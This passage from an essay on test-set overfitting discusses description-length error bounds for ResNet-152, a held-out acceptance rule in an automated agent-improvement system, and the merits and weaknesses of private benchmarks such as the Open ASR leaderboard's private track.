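Arora and Zhang calculated this for ResNet-152, an image network from 2015, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The referee's knowledge stops in 2012, so the description can mention without definition momentum, a standard training technique that people had studied long before. But it has to define batch normalization, a later invention that may have become popular because it raised scores on test sets like this one. That definition takes about 100 bits. Arora and Zhang counted English text in two ways, at one bit per character or ten bits per word. They also calculated the length with and without assuming that the referee knew AlexNet, a 2012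 network whose developers may have designed it before seeing this test set.

| English text | Referee knows AlexNet | Description (bits) | Upper bound on true error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | yes | 426 | 7.39 |
| 10 bits per word | yes | 556 | 7.89 |
| 1 bit per character | no | 729 | 8.49 |
| 10 bits per word | no | 1,032 | 9.49 |

The network's measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among its top five guesses. The true error could thus be up to 2.9 points higher in the first row and 5.0 points higher in the last. These margins rule out severe overfitting to a test set used in tens of thousands of papers, but they are too wide to show whether small gains are real. With these settings, the description would have to be about two bits long to reduce the margin to half a point.

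The bound also covers only adaptive overfitting and sampling error, because it refers to the population the original test set was drawn from. The method in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, by Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, has the same limit. It alters the test images to create difficult variants, calculates a second estimate of the error from these, and treats a large enough difference between the two estimates as a sign of overfitting.

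### Automated improvement with a held-out check

Automated systems that improve themselves need this kind of check at every step. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes one that revises an AI agent that answers questions about long chat histories. In each round, a language model analyses the agent's failures on 50 questions and writes a repair, usually an addition to the agent's instructions. If the repair helps on those 50 questions, the system tests it on 100 others and accepts it only if accuracy there does not fall.

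The gain on the first 50 questions was a poor guide to the held-out gain. In one early run, accuracy on those questions rose from 70% to 88%, while held-out accuracy rose by 4 points. Nakajima then ran the system on five different splits of the same 500 questions. The final held-out gain was between 5 and 10 points on four splits and 1 point on the fifth.

These gains are probably overstated, because the system uses the same 100 questions to decide whether to accept each repair. Once it accepts one repair, the questions are no longer a held-out set for later ones. The best split gained 10 points after four accepted repairs, and Nakajima acknowledges that the p-value of 0.006 for that gain doesn't account for the repeated decisions.

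In the fifth split, the standard for accepting repairs was too low. The system accepted six. One of the changes to the instructions showed a held-out gain of 9 points, but the last two showed gains of 0 and 1, and the final agent was only 1 point better than the original. Nakajima reports the 1-point gain because choosing the best intermediate version would have meant selecting on the outcome.

The rule accepted any repair that did not lower the score on the 100 questions. A useless repair that changes the correctness of 13 answers, as the final set of repairs did in the fifth split, would pass half the time. Nakajima suggests requiring a gain of about 2 points, but such a repair would still pass 29% of the time. The Ladder's margin of one standard error would be 3.6 points here. Across all five splits, 14 of the 16 repairs that reached the held-out questions passed, so most rejections came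 from the check on the first 50 questions.

Nakajima also proposes stopping once further repairs no longer bring clear gains, then scoring the finished agent on a third set of questions not used in any decision. The third set would not prevent bad repairs from being accepted, but it would give an unbiased estimate of the total gain.

### Private test sets

A test set that only its owner can see protects against some of these problems. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes a private track added that May to the leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition models. Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied eleven sets of English recordings, about 30 hours in all, with several accents and both scripted and conversational speech. Developers submit a model with its scores on the public data. The organisers verify those scores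 and run the model on the private recordings themselves.

The leaderboard's maintainers publish only an overall average and separate averages for scripted speech, conversational speech, American accents and other accents. They withhold the scores on the eleven individual sets so that developers can't target one company's recordings or one accent. Users can see how a model's rank changes when the average includes the private data, a direct but rough check on whether its lead carries over.

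The check is rough because outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval from the averages, which don't show how often two models disagree or how many speakers a lead depends on. A model that moves up two places may have a real advantage or may just have done well on a few speakers.

Another weakness is that both suppliers also sell recordings for training speech models, as a researcher at a speech technology firm noted in a comment on the announcement. Hugging Face asked them not to give the private recordings to clients, but concedes that similar recordings could still help those clients. It weights the two suppliers' data equally, which limits the advantage of buying from one supplier but not from both. By default, the leaderboard's main average excludes the private data. This keeps the suppliers from influencing the main ranking, but the ranking most visitors see still depends entirely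 on public test data.

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a benchmark's content should be private but its design should be public, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their examples are the SAT, a US college admission test with secret questions and published validity studies, and NIST's face recognition tests, which use secret images and published protocols. NIST also has no competing product. Scale AI, by contrast, ranks language models on private questions and sells training data to model developers, so its questions may resemble the data its clients have bought, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

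They treat the scoring rules and the formula for the overall score as content to hide, which goes too far for anyone who wants to check a gain. Without knowing how an evaluator computed a score, nobody can tell how large its sampling error is or whether a change in class mix could have moved it. Hugging Face's choice to publish the formulas and hide the recordings seems better.

A private test set can also stop being private through use. If a model runs only on its company's servers, the evaluator has to send it every question, and the company can record them. Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend treating test data as leaked once anyone has sent it to a model, and accept that this makes results harder to reproduce. The Open ASR organisers avoid exposing their test data in this way when they can run a model themselves.

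Scores on a private test set still reveal information about it, even if the questions stay hidden. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best one inflates its score, just as on a public set.

Truong and colleagues recommend replacing private questions regularly and limiting how often any model is exposed to them. When organisers retire a set, they could also publish it with every model's answers. Outsiders could then look for duplicates, resample whole speakers and recompute past gains without seeing questions still in use.
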